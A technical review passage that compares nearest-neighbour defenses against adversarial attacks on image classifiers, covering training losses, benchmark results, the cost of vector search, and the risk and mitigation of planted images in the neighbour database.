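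$$L_{\text{sn}} = -\frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / T}}$$

The fraction is the chance that a neighbour drawn at random for point $i$, with closer points more likely to be drawn, has the same label as $i$. A low loss means that most points are near others of their own class, so a nearest-neighbour vote on that layer would be accurate. A class can form several separate clusters, as long as each cluster contains only that class.

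For example, four points might lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 4, with classes {0, 1} and {3, 4} and a temperature $T$ of 1. For the point at 1, the point at 0 has a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, and the points at 3 and 4 have weights of 0.018 and 0.0001. The chance of drawing the point at 0, which is in the same class, is therefore about 0.95, and its negative logarithm is 0.049. For the point at 0, the negative logarithm is only 0.0003. The points at 3 and 4 give the same two values by symmetry, so the loss, which is the average over all four points, is about 0.025.

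Now let the classes be {0, 3} and {1, 4}. For the point at 0, the other point in its class is at distance 3 and has a weight of 0.0001, while the point at 1, from the other class, has a weight of 0.368. The chance of drawing the point from the same class falls to about 0.0003, and the loss for the whole set is about 8.0.

At a low temperature, only the closest points affect the loss. As the temperature rises, distant points come to count almost as much as near ones, and the loss for both arrangements approaches $\log 3$, or about 1.10, because each point has one classmate among the three others.

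| Temperature | Classes {0, 1} and {3, 4} | Classes {0, 3} and {1, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

Frosst and colleagues use the lowest loss that any temperature gives, so they don't have to choose a temperature. In the example, this loss is 0 for the separated classes and 1.10 for the mixed ones. In practice, they start from a preset temperature and adjust it by gradient descent.

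### Mixing the classes on purpose

During ordinary training of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, Frosst and colleagues saw entanglement in the network's last block drop sharply at first, then rise in every layer of the block except the final one. They concluded that hidden layers learn features that several classes share (a wheel feature, for instance, would serve both cars and trucks), while the last layer has to tell the classes apart.

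They then encouraged this mixing by adding the soft nearest-neighbour loss to cross-entropy, the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{hidden layers}} L_{\text{sn}}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Because $\alpha$ is negative, training lowers the total loss by raising entanglement in the hidden layers, while the cross-entropy term keeps the final scores apart. An automatic search on CIFAR-10 that allowed positive and negative values of $\alpha$ also selected large negative ones.

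| Dataset | Best run, with mixing | Best run, cross-entropy only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.23% | 98.83% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.48% | 90.42% |
| SVHN | 88.81% | 87.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.22% | 90.78% |

These gains are small. Over 100 runs on CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose from 89.71% to 89.90%. The averages printed for SVHN are probably a copying error, because they are the same two numbers and are higher than the best SVHN runs. Frosst and colleagues left out dropout and other regularizers to study the loss in isolation, so the gain might shrink in a network that already uses them. On SVHN, the mixed network began to overfit about 5,000 training steps later than the ordinary one.

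For a neighbour-based defense, the effect on DkNN's credibility score matters more. Frosst and colleagues attacked networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN with FGSM and BIM, at perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 0.5, and compared average credibility with accuracy at each size. Credibility and accuracy agreed more closely in the mixed networks, both for white-box attacks and for attacks made on another network. Their explanation is that mixed layers keep unusual inputs away from ordinary ones, so an attacked image has fewer neighbours from the predicted class than a normal image.

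This evidence is weaker than it seems because matching averages don't show how well a threshold would sort individual images, and the attacks followed the network's own loss without trying to change the neighbours. Mixing also lowers the number of agreeing neighbours that counts as normal. Suppose a clean image typically has 70 of its 75 neighbours from its own class in an ordinary layer, but only 40 in a mixed one. To make a wrong answer look normal, an attacker then needs 40 neighbours from the wrong class instead of 70.

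BIM images computed on a different network also fooled mixed networks less often than ordinary ones, even when the attacker had trained that other network with the same mixing loss. Frosst and colleagues link this to the direction of the gradients. For two ordinary networks, the gradients that FGSM follows formed shared clusters on a two-dimensional map, but the clusters no longer lined up when one or both networks were mixed. This could help against an attacker without access to the network, but an attacker with access can still follow its gradients. Frosst and colleagues say they do not claim robustness to adversarial examples, only that mixing helps to tell outliers from real data.

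### What adversarial training does to the layers

Frosst and colleagues also asked whether mixed classes make a network easier to attack, since the margins between classes shrink. They trained two MNIST networks with cross-entropy alone, one on clean images and one on PGD images, and measured entanglement on 128 test images at a temperature of 100.

| Layer | Trained on clean images | Trained on PGD images |
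|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Second convolution | 0.75 | 1.97 |
| Fully connected | 1.75 | 0.46 |
| Class scores | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The robust network's convolutional layers were more mixed than the ordinary network's, although it was not trained to make them so. Its fully connected layer was much less mixed. Frosst and colleagues cite the convolutional result as support for their approach.

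The fixed temperature makes these numbers hard to interpret. If every coordinate in the four-point example shrinks to a tenth of its size, the loss at a temperature of 1 rises from 0.025 to 1.04, the same as in the table's last row, yet every point keeps the same neighbours. An adversarially trained network probably produces smaller distances in its early layers, because training teaches it to react less to small changes in the image. With ten classes, complete mixing would give a loss of about 2.3, so 2.21 could mean that the classes are thoroughly mixed or that 100 is too high a temperature for that layer. The temperature may also explain the ordinary network's 1.75, which looks odd because the next layer separates the classes almost perfectly. Using the lowest loss over all temperatures, as in the training objective, would have avoided the problem.

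### Pulling the classes apart under attack

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) looked at where PGD moves an image's representation in the penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores. In an undefended network, attacked truck images that the network classified as birds ended up in the middle of the real birds. In an adversarially trained network, most such images were still inside the bird cluster.

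Their remedy is the triplet loss, which compares three images at a time. The *anchor* $a'$ is an attacked image, the *positive* $p$ is a clean image of the same class, and the *negative* $n$ is a clean image of another class:

$$L_{\text{trip}} = \max\big( D(a', p) - D(a', n) + m,\; 0 \big)$$

$D$ is a distance based on the angle between two representations, and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 0.1, an attacked truck image that is 0.30 from a clean truck image and 0.25 from a bird image has a loss of 0.15. If training changes those distances to 0.20 and 0.40, the loss falls to 0. Mao and colleagues add this term to ordinary adversarial training, so the network also learns from the labels of the PGD images.

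Mao and colleagues use the closest wrong-class image in the training batch as the negative, because most images of other classes are already far away and the network learns nothing from them. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 20 random starts, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.21% |
| Adversarial training and triplet loss, random negative | 81.02% | 45.55% |
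| Adversarial training and triplet loss, closest negative | 86.21% | 50.03% |

Almost all of the gain therefore came from searching for the nearest wrong-class image during training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gain over adversarial training was only about a point, and clean accuracy fell from 44.77% to 40.89%.

Mao and colleagues also classified images by a vote among their 50 nearest neighbours in the trained feature space. The vote was right on 51.74% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47.46% using features from plain adversarial training. The attacks didn't target the vote, so these figures are upper limits on its accuracy against attacks that do.

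Detectability was measured as the distance from misclassified images to the clean images of the wrong class, divided by the average distance among those clean images. A ratio near 1 means that, by distance, the attacked images look like ordinary members of the wrong class. The triplet loss raised the ratio from 1.31 to 1.85 on MNIST, but only from 1.05 to 1.09 on CIFAR-10, and it stayed at 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet. At least on average, a detector that relies on neighbour distances would struggle to tell attacked images from clean ones on the two harder datasets.

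Other researchers have varied the idea. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) applies a triplet loss to the network's last fully connected layer and combines it with existing defenses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) adds a second triplet term for invariance attacks, which change what an image shows while the network's label stays the same. A network that learns to ignore small changes may also ignore the ones that matter, and the second term addresses that risk.

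Frosst and colleagues compared their soft nearest-neighbour loss with the triplet loss by *raising* the triplet loss in the hidden layers of an MNIST network. This did not improve the match between credibility and accuracy. The triplet loss uses one positive and one negative example per anchor, while the soft nearest-neighbour loss uses every point in the batch. In a two-dimensional test, raising the triplet loss packed the points around a circle, whereas raising the soft nearest-neighbour loss spread them out.

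### Training against an attack on the neighbours

The ASK defense trains the network on the same loss that the ASK attack raises. For each training image, Wang and colleagues make two attacked versions. One raises the network's cross-entropy loss, as in ordinary adversarial training. The other raises the ASK loss at a chosen layer. Training then lowers the sum of the two losses:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{ce}}(x^{\text{adv1}}, y) + \lambda \, L_{\text{ASK}}(x^{\text{adv2}}, y)$$

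In training, the ASK loss computes each class similarity as a sum of exponentials instead of the exponential of an average. This makes the loss almost the same as the soft nearest-neighbour loss of an attacked image, with cosine similarity in place of squared distance. Wang and colleagues train their network to lower the ASK loss, while Frosst and colleagues train theirs to raise the soft nearest-neighbour loss.

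The comparison below uses the same networks and datasets as the ASK attack tests, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD attacks the network's own answer, and ASK attacks the nearest-neighbour vote. The middle row for each dataset shows adversarial training with the soft nearest-neighbour loss added.

| Dataset | Training | Network, PGD | Vote at block 4, ASK | Vote at blocks 3 and 4, ASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
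| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 31.7% | 36.7% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | With soft nearest-neighbour loss | 30.9% | 41.7% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ASK defense | 40.4% | 43.6% | 45.9% |
| Imagenette | Adversarial training | 19.6% | 26.7% | 34.5% |
| Imagenette | With soft nearest-neighbour loss | 23.1% | 30.3% | 34.1% |
| Imagenette | ASK defense | 29.9% | 30.6% | 35.8% |

The ASK defense helped the network more than it helped the vote. On Imagenette, the network gained 10 points, while the two-block vote gained 1.3. After ASK training, a vote at block 4 was only 3.2 points better than the network on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points better on Imagenette, so a defender who trains this way has less reason to keep a database of neighbours.

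The baseline is also weak. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained it with budgets of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on Imagenette, but tested it at 8/255. Mao and colleagues trained their baseline at 8/255 and got 45.21% on CIFAR-10, more than the ASK-trained network's 40.4%, although their network was larger. When Wang and colleagues replaced ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, another widely used method, the ASK loss added 7 points to the two-block vote at 8/255 and 2.5 points at 4/255.

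AdvKNN, an older attack that imitates the vote with a small trained layer, cut the vote's accuracy at block 4 to 41.15% on the network trained with the soft nearest-neighbour loss, slightly lower than ASK did. The ASK-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under AdvKNN and 68.1% under the older sigmoid attack, so ASK was still the strongest of the three attacks on that network. But the network was trained against ASK, and an attack with a different objective might do better.

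### Do the results conflict?

If mixing works as Frosst and colleagues describe, an attacked image will have unusually few neighbours from its predicted class, and a detector can flag it. If separation under attack works, the image will keep most of its neighbours from the true class, and a vote among its neighbours will still give the right label. A defense could in principle benefit from both.

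Part of the disagreement is about which layers should mix classes. Frosst and colleagues write that mixing helps the hidden layers that extract features, but not the penultimate layer, where Mao and colleagues apply the triplet loss. In Frosst and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, classes are mixed in the convolutional layers and well separated in the fully connected one, which fits both views if the temperature hasn't distorted the measurements.

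But the choice of layer can't explain all the results. The ASK defense separates classes at the fourth of VGG16's five convolutional blocks, well before the penultimate layer, and it improved both the vote and the network. The soft nearest-neighbour loss at the same block also improved the vote. Wang and colleagues cite this loss as Frosst's regularizer, so it presumably mixed the classes. If so, mixing and separating classes at that block both helped the vote, but separating them helped more, and it alone helped the CIFAR-10 network itself.

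Results from Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 defense point to a different factor. They trained MNIST networks with the soft nearest-neighbour loss, both to mix the classes and to pull them apart, and reported the version that worked best, which pulled them apart. A vote among 75 neighbours on its third convolutional layer had the highest clean accuracy of any features they tried, 99.40%, but was the easiest to fool, needing an average L2 change of 1.71, compared with 2.11 for an ordinary network's features. Since the reported version was their best, mixing evidently didn't make the vote robust either.

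They trace this to sensitivity, which they measure as the largest factor by which a tiny change in the image can grow on its way to the layer. It was 26 for the ordinary network and 38 for the one with separated classes. To pack each class tightly and leave wide gaps between classes, the network has to stretch the space between them, which also stretches an attacker's change. In terms of the sampling condition for feature space, separating clean images increases the distance $r$ to the boundary between classes, but also increases the shift $s$ that the attacker can cause.

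Mao's and Wang's losses avoid this because they are computed on attacked images. The network can lower such a loss only if the attacked image stays closer to its own class than to others, so widening the gaps doesn't help if the shift grows equally. Using attacked images in the loss therefore seems to matter more than which layer the loss acts on. Sensitivity alone doesn't determine how easily a network is fooled, because multiplying all the features by ten would increase sensitivity tenfold without changing any neighbour. Sitawarin and Wagner call their measurements far from accurate gauges of robustness, and one of their networks had a sensitivity of only 2 but was no harder to fool than the ordinary one.

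### Neighbour votes on adversarially trained features

The simplest way to get robust neighbours is to train a network adversarially, freeze it, and replace its last layer with a vote among nearest neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner tried this with a single layer and 75 neighbours. The table gives each version's clean accuracy on MNIST and the average L2 change needed to fool it. They attacked the networks with the CW attack and the votes with a gradient attack similar to their sigmoid attack.

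| Features | Network, clean | Network, change needed | Vote, clean | Vote, change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78% | 1.47 | 98.70% | 2.11 |
| Network adversarially trained with an L2 budget | 94.70% | 2.91 | 97.26% | 3.04 |
| Autoencoder | – | – | 95.09% | 3.07 |
| Raw pixels | – | – | 94.57% | 3.14 |

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input without using labels. Nearest-neighbour votes on its features and on raw pixels were about as hard to fool as a vote on adversarially trained features, but less accurate. On the adversarially trained network, the vote's clearest benefit was a 2.6-point rise in clean accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that adversarial training limits how sharply a network's output can change, and that a vote can distinguish nearby classes more sharply.

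On MNIST, adversarial training doubled the average change needed to fool the network, from 1.47 to 2.91, and the nearest-neighbour vote raised it another 4%, to 3.04. The same researchers' improved attack of 2020 probably cancels that 4% gain, since it lowered the estimate for a similar classifier by 22%. The paper's introduction mixes results from two models when it describes its best MNIST model. The average change of 3.07 comes from the autoencoder, while the 1.7-point loss of clean accuracy compared with the best earlier defense comes from the adversarially trained network.

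On CIFAR-10 the vote seemed to contribute more. When an attacker was limited to an L2 change of 1, an adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 49.2% accuracy and the vote had 63.7%. At a limit of 1.5, the figures were 27.1% and 51.5%. With an ordinary ResNet the vote was less accurate than the network, so its benefit depends on the features. Autoencoders and other networks trained without labels were no use on CIFAR-10, because the vote's accuracy on unaltered images was too low.

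Sitawarin and Wagner also trained an autoencoder specifically for their single-neighbour guarantee, adding a loss term that pushes each image away from the closest image of another class in the batch. The guarantee shrank with depth because the deeper layers reduced the distances between classes. The average guaranteed L2 change was 0.96 on raw pixels, 0.86 at the first layer and 0.39 at the bottleneck, the layer where the added term acted. Clean accuracy rose from 96.8% to 97.5%.

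### DAEkNN and the source of its gains

In Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors (DAEkNN), Wang and colleagues (2021) train a network adversarially and add PGD-attacked copies of the training images to the database. They search the clean and attacked images separately, then combine the two votes at each layer, giving more weight to the group whose neighbours are closer. For example, if the clean neighbours are at a distance of 1.0 and the attacked ones at 0.5, the weights are 0.38 and 0.62.

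They argue that attacked images differ from clean training images in similar ways, so an attacked image should have better neighbours among other attacked images. They also tested versions with each part removed in turn, which separates the contributions. These are the CIFAR-10 results for VGG16, with votes at blocks 3 and 4 and ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Vote | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
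| Ordinary | none | 92.24% | 0.06% |
| Ordinary | clean neighbours (DkNN) | 91.78% | 0.06% |
| Ordinary | clean and attacked neighbours | 85.96% | 13.10% |
| Adversarially trained | none | 85.56% | 31.62% |
| Adversarially trained | clean neighbours | 79.90% | 46.66% |
| Adversarially trained | clean and attacked neighbours (DAEkNN) | 78.44% | 50.48% |

Wang and colleagues report a 50-point gain over DkNN. Adversarial training alone accounts for nearly 32 of those points. A vote among clean neighbours adds 15 more, although the same vote added nothing to the ordinary network. Attacked neighbours, the new part of the method, add less than 4. On MNIST, adversarial training alone accounts for 62 of the 68 points.

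The 15-point gain from the vote is probably an overestimate, because PGD here followed the network's cross-entropy loss and did not target the vote. In the ASK experiments, the adversarially trained VGG16 scored 31.65% under PGD, almost the same as this network. A vote at the same two blocks scored only 41.0% under an attack aimed at the vote, a gain of about 9 points. DAEkNN's attacked neighbours also came from PGD on the same network at the same budget as the test attack, so the database held images very similar to the test images. A different attack might produce images with fewer close matches in the database.

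On CIFAR-10, DAEkNN loses more than 13 points of clean accuracy compared with DkNN, and 7 compared with the adversarially trained network. The paper describes its robustness as coming "without appreciable loss of standard accuracy", which is reasonable for MNIST, where the loss was under a point, but not for CIFAR-10. Most of the 7 points come from the vote, which lowered the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 85.56% to 79.90%. Without a vote, Mao's larger network, trained adversarially at the full budget, scored 87.14% on clean images and 45.72% under 20 steps of PGD.

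### How much robustness do current networks have?

Adversarial training has improved a great deal since these experiments. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that a 2023 network by Wang and others reached 70.69% accuracy under attack on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A fast training method from 2020 scored 43.21%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks the 2023 network fifth and a larger one by Bartoldson and others first, so the best score is higher. None of these networks needs a neighbour search, and the fifth-ranked one scores about 25 points higher than the best ASK-trained vote, even though that vote faced a less varied set of attacks.

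On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists MeanSparse Swin-L with 78.80% accuracy on clean images and 62.12% under attack. RobustBench uses a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, half its CIFAR-10 budget, so scores on the two datasets aren't directly comparable. The robust CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* lists for the L-infinity budget score between 82% and 94% on clean images, while its ordinary reference network scores 99.44%. The gap remains substantial in its comparisons of robust and ordinary networks of the same design.

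The neighbour votes in these experiments all ran on much weaker networks. A vote might still add a few points to a strong network, but in the ASK results its advantage shrank as the network's own robustness grew.

Training that shapes distances between classes has become common for other reasons. Supervised contrastive learning pulls together images with the same label and pushes the rest apart, much as the triplet loss does. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) credits it with crucial advantages over cross-entropy in adversarial robustness, but the paper's experiments concern how well such networks can be explained. Sitawarin and Wagner's MNIST result is a reason for caution, because a loss that separated clean images made a neighbour vote more accurate but also easier to fool.

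## What does neighbour search cost, and who controls the database?

A neighbour vote raises accuracy under attack by a few points, but the defender has to store and search a database, and an attacker may be able to add to it.

### Why exact search is slow

The direct method compares the query with every stored vector, so the work grows with the number of vectors times the number of values in each (*I/O Optimizations for Graph-Based Disk-Resident Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, 2026). At 256 values per image, searching the 50 billion images in the largest web database would take 12.8 trillion multiplications per query. A machine that does a trillion a second would need about 13 seconds, and it would also have to read all the vectors.

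In two or three dimensions, a search can skip most comparisons by grouping nearby points and ignoring any group whose closest edge is further away than the best neighbour found so far. In *The Faiss library*, Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) write that with many dimensions such exact methods are no faster than comparing the query with every point. In high dimensions, the nearest point is often almost as far away as a typical one, so the search can rule out hardly any groups.

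Large systems therefore use approximate search, which misses some neighbours. The usual measure of its accuracy is recall@$k$, the share of the true $k$ nearest vectors that the search returns. A recall@10 of 0.9 means the search finds, on average, nine of the ten nearest vectors.

### One query with locality-sensitive hashing

DkNN uses locality-sensitive hashing, which is designed to give similar vectors the same short key. The scheme comes from *Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance* (2015). *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) explains that its hash function rotates a vector at random and outputs the closest axis with its sign. After rotation, the similar vectors (0.2, −0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.85, 0.43) both give "minus axis 2", while (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) gives "plus axis 1". Several such hashes form a key, and the index keeps several tables, each with its own rotations.

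For one image, DkNN does the following at each layer.

1. Compute the layer's output for the image.
2. In each table, compute the key and collect the stored images that have the same key.
3. Look under the next most likely keys too. For the first vector above, the runner-up is "plus axis 3".
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and every candidate, and keep the best 75.

The search misses a true neighbour if it finds it in none of the tables. If each table has a 30% chance of finding it and the tables are independent, ten tables miss it 2.8% of the time, or about two neighbours in 75. Using extra keys in step 3 gives the same success rate with fewer tables, which saves memory.

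*Multi-Level Spherical Locality Sensitive Hashing For Approximate Near Neighbors* (2017) reports that this scheme ran ten times faster than an optimized version of an older hash on collections of 100,000 to 100 million points. Douze and colleagues say that indexes fitted to the data usually do better than hashing, because random rotations ignore how the data are distributed. The choice of method hardly mattered for DkNN's own experiments. With 60,000 MNIST images and a layer of 20,000 values, an exact search takes 1.2 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor finishes in well under a second.

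### One query in a compressed index

Dubey and colleagues searched their web images with Faiss, the library that Douze and colleagues describe. For the 50-billion-image database, they computed features as in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018). That paper had built a Faiss index of 3.5 billion Instagram images to look for copies of test pictures.

That index describes each image's 256 values with two codes. The coarse code splits the values into two halves and replaces each half with the closest of 16,384 typical patterns. Each pair of patterns defines a cell, and the 268 million possible cells hold about 13 images each on average. The fine code subtracts the cell's patterns from the image's values and splits the remainder into 32 groups of eight. For each group, it stores which of 256 typical patterns is closest, using one byte per group, or 32 bytes per image.

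A query then runs like this.

1. Reduce the new image's features to the same 256 values.
2. Find the 256 closest cells. On average they hold about 3,300 images, roughly one in a million of the collection.
3. Estimate the distance to each of those images from its 32-byte code, by adding up 32 partial distances.
4. Keep the 128 images with the smallest estimates.
5. Recompute the full 2,048 features of those 128 images and measure the exact distances.

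The re-check in step 5 suits a one-off search for duplicates. In a defense, it would require running the network on 128 stored pictures for each suspect image, unless the defender kept the full features on disk. Dubey and colleagues don't describe such a re-check.

### How much there is to store

Storing 256 four-byte numbers for each of 50 billion images takes 51.2 terabytes. Dubey and colleagues compressed the features further but do not give the size in bytes in their paper or its supplement. They probably used the 32-byte codes of the 2018 index, though this is unconfirmed. If so, the codes would take 1.6 terabytes, and an eight-byte identifier for each image would add 0.4 terabytes.

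The stored predictions may take more space than the features. The defense looks up a prediction for every neighbour, and storing all 1,000 softmax values at four bytes each would take 200 terabytes for 50 billion images. The diversity-based weights use only the 21 largest values. Storing just those, plus two bytes each for the class number, would cut the total to 6.3 terabytes but make the average slightly inaccurate.

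DkNN multiplies the storage needed because it keeps every layer's output for every training image. The table shows this increase for the four ResNet-50 layers that Dubey and colleagues tried, which are only some of the network's layers.

| Stored for each image | Size per image | ImageNet training set (1.28 million) | 50 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, full output | 6.0 MB | 7.7 TB | 301,000 TB |
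| Latest of the four, full output | 0.4 MB | 514 GB | 20,000 TB |
| Four layers, 256 numbers each | 4 KB | 5.2 GB | 205 TB |
| Latest layer, 256 numbers | 1 KB | 1.3 GB | 51 TB |
| Latest layer, 32-byte code | 32 bytes | 41 MB | 1.6 TB |

Storing the full outputs of four layers takes 15 times as much space as storing only the last of the four, because early layers have the largest outputs. Reducing each layer's output to 256 numbers lowers the ratio to four.

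If the defender retrains the feature extractor, every stored image has to go through it again. At 2,500 images a second per graphics processor, 50 billion images would take about 5,600 processor-hours.

### How fast the search runs

*LAANN* (Kang, Yang and Li, 2026) timed disk-based search systems on one workstation with 128 GB of memory and a 1 TB solid-state drive. These systems keep compressed vectors in memory and read the full ones from disk. They search by following links between vectors in a graph towards the query. In the older systems measured, waiting for the disk takes up over 90% of the search time. LAANN reduces disk reads by first exploring the vectors already in memory. The table compares it with DiskANN, Microsoft's widely used library, at a recall@10 of 0.9.

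| Collection | Memory allowed | DiskANN, queries per second | LAANN, queries per second | LAANN, time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million image-patch descriptors (128 bytes each) | 6.4 GB | 1,101 | 3,826 | 4.2 ms |
| 100 million network features (384 bytes each) | 19 GB | 2,833 | 9,517 | 1.7 ms |
| 1 billion image-patch descriptors (128 bytes each) | 38 GB | about 480 | 1,148 | 13.9 ms |

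So a desktop machine can search a billion vectors in about 14 milliseconds. The defense would be somewhat slower, because it retrieves 50 neighbours instead of 10 and its uncompressed vectors are eight times as large as those in the last row. Higher recall also slows the search. *Scalable Disk-Based Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with Page-Aligned Graph* (2025) found that competing systems needed much longer candidate lists to reach a recall of 0.95, and that its own system answered billion-scale queries at that recall with 55% to 87% less delay.

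Search time grows much more slowly than the database. Douze and colleagues fitted search time to a power of the database size and got an exponent of 0.34 when the search had to find the single nearest vector 90% of the time, and 0.45 for 99%. If the fit holds beyond the billion vectors they measured, going from one billion to 50 billion images makes a search about four to six times slower. They also describe an index of 1.5 trillion vectors, compressed to 54 bytes each, that takes about a second per query with the work spread over 20 servers. Storage and the cost of collecting and processing the images are bigger obstacles to the web-scale defense than search time.

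### What missed neighbours do to a vote

At a recall of 0.9, a search for 75 neighbours misses seven or eight of the true ones and returns more distant ones instead. If the image is deep inside its class, these substitutes have the same label, so the prediction stays the same. If its neighbours have mixed labels, the substitutes can change the predicted class.

DkNN tolerates missed neighbours for ordinary images. Its calibration images go through the same index, so the misses also affect the calibration scores, and the conformal guarantee holds for any fixed scoring function.

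Benchmark recall is averaged over ordinary queries, so it does not measure recall on attacked images. Douze and colleagues drew their queries from the same distribution as the stored vectors and did not study other queries. An attacker who knows the rotations or cell boundaries could look for a small change that moves the image into a cell away from stored images of its true class. The search would then miss those neighbours, and a published recall of 0.9 does not limit how many it misses.

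Approximation can also make the attack slightly harder for an attacker who has to imitate the index. Suppose an attacker using exact search gets 45 neighbours from the wrong class and 30 from the true class. If the real index misses a tenth of each group and every substitute comes from the true class, the wrong class still wins by about 40 to 35. A defender who rebuilds the tables with new random rotations changes which neighbours are missed, but the same small margin is enough for the attack to survive that too.

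### Planted neighbours

The attacks described so far all change the query. Someone who can add images to the database can change the query's neighbours without changing the query itself. Neither Papernot and McDaniel nor Dubey and colleagues tested a database that had been tampered with, so what follows is a calculation, not a measured success rate.

If DkNN uses four layers and 75 neighbours at each, 300 votes determine the label. An attacker can add near-copies of one target picture to the training set, all with the same wrong label. A close enough copy is a neighbour at all four layers and counts as four votes, so 38 copies, or 0.06% of a training set of 60,000, supply 152 votes and decide the label. Sixty copies supply 240 votes, which gave a credibility of 0.12 in the earlier worked example, enough to pass a threshold of 0.1. The attacker doesn't need to alter the target picture.

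In the web-scale defense, the network predicts each uploaded image's label, so the uploader can't choose it. An attacker has to upload altered copies that the network confidently mislabels and that stay close to the target at the layer used for the search. The defense's results against black-box attacks suggest that such copies are possible.

The number of copies an attacker must plant depends on how the neighbours are weighted. If the other neighbours are all certain of the true class, the attacker needs 26 of the 50 places. The attacker needs fewer if each of the others splits its softmax output evenly between the true class and another class that varies from neighbour to neighbour. Diversity-based weighting then gives each of them a weight of 2.38, half of which goes to the true class, and gives a fully confident planted image a weight of 20. Three planted images give their class a total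 of 60, while the other 47 neighbours give the true class 56. The weighting that raised accuracy on clean and attacked images therefore also reduces the number of images an attacker must plant.

An attacker may find it easy to add images to the database. Dubey and colleagues chose the images for their best database by hashtag, and anyone can post a public picture with the right tag. Some public uploads already match test images by accident. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* found copies of 150 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images among its 3.5 billion Instagram images.

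The size of the database protects against an attacker who wants to spoil answers in general. If planted images are spread like ordinary ones, the attacker must supply 2% of the collection, or a billion images out of 50 billion, to take one of the 50 neighbour places for an average query. Size doesn't protect a single picture chosen in advance, because the attacker only has to plant copies of it that are closer than its real neighbours.

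Detectors that store past queries, such as AdvQDet, let users add to the database by design. In principle, someone could submit many variants of a popular picture so that the detector flags the next person who sends it. Users have far less control in content moderation as Douze and colleagues describe it. There, the index holds examples that people have labelled as violating a policy, and the system passes matches to further classifiers or human reviewers. To plant an entry, an attacker has to get it past the labellers.

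### What the defender can do

Removing near-duplicates should catch the crudest version of the attack, which plants copies of one picture. Curators of training data already do this at scale, though for other reasons. *DINOv2* (2023) describes finding the 64 nearest neighbours of each of 1.3 billion images and keeping one image from every group of duplicates. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports that a similar step removed about 20% of a web collection. That step sorts the images into 16,000 clusters and compares them only within a cluster, so an attacker could try to place copies on both sides of a cluster boundary. An attacker can also make the copies just different enough to avoid being flagged as duplicates, and loosening the similarity threshold to catch them would remove genuine pictures.

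Label checks work best after that step. A defender can run the neighbour vote on each stored image and flag those whose neighbours carry another label, much as Papernot and McDaniel found mislabelled test digits. But this check is weaker against 38 planted copies, because each has the other 37 among its 75 nearest neighbours, and they supply nearly half the votes. For web images, the defender can label the database with a different network from the one that computes the search features. Dubey and colleagues suggest making the two models less alike as future work, without mentioning planted images. A planted copy would then have to get the wrong label from one network while keeping its position in the other's feature space.

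Capping each neighbour's influence more predictably raises the number of images an attacker needs. If every neighbour casts one equal vote for its top class, three confident images count as only three votes, and the attacker again needs 26 when the other neighbours agree. According to the supplement, this vote on the billion-image database scores 1.3 points lower than the diversity-based weights on clean images and 4.4 points lower under the gray-box attack. A larger $k$ also proportionally raises the number of copies needed, but brings in more distant neighbours. A limit of one vote per uploading account would force the attacker to run many accounts.

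The defender also has to be able to remove planted images, and how easy this is depends on the type of index. Douze and colleagues explain that the cell-based indexes in Faiss support removal by identifier, though they may have to scan the lists to find an entry unless the defender keeps an extra lookup table. Faiss's version of HNSW, the most popular graph index for medium-sized collections, doesn't support removal. A defender who uses it would have to filter the planted images out of each search or rebuild the graph.
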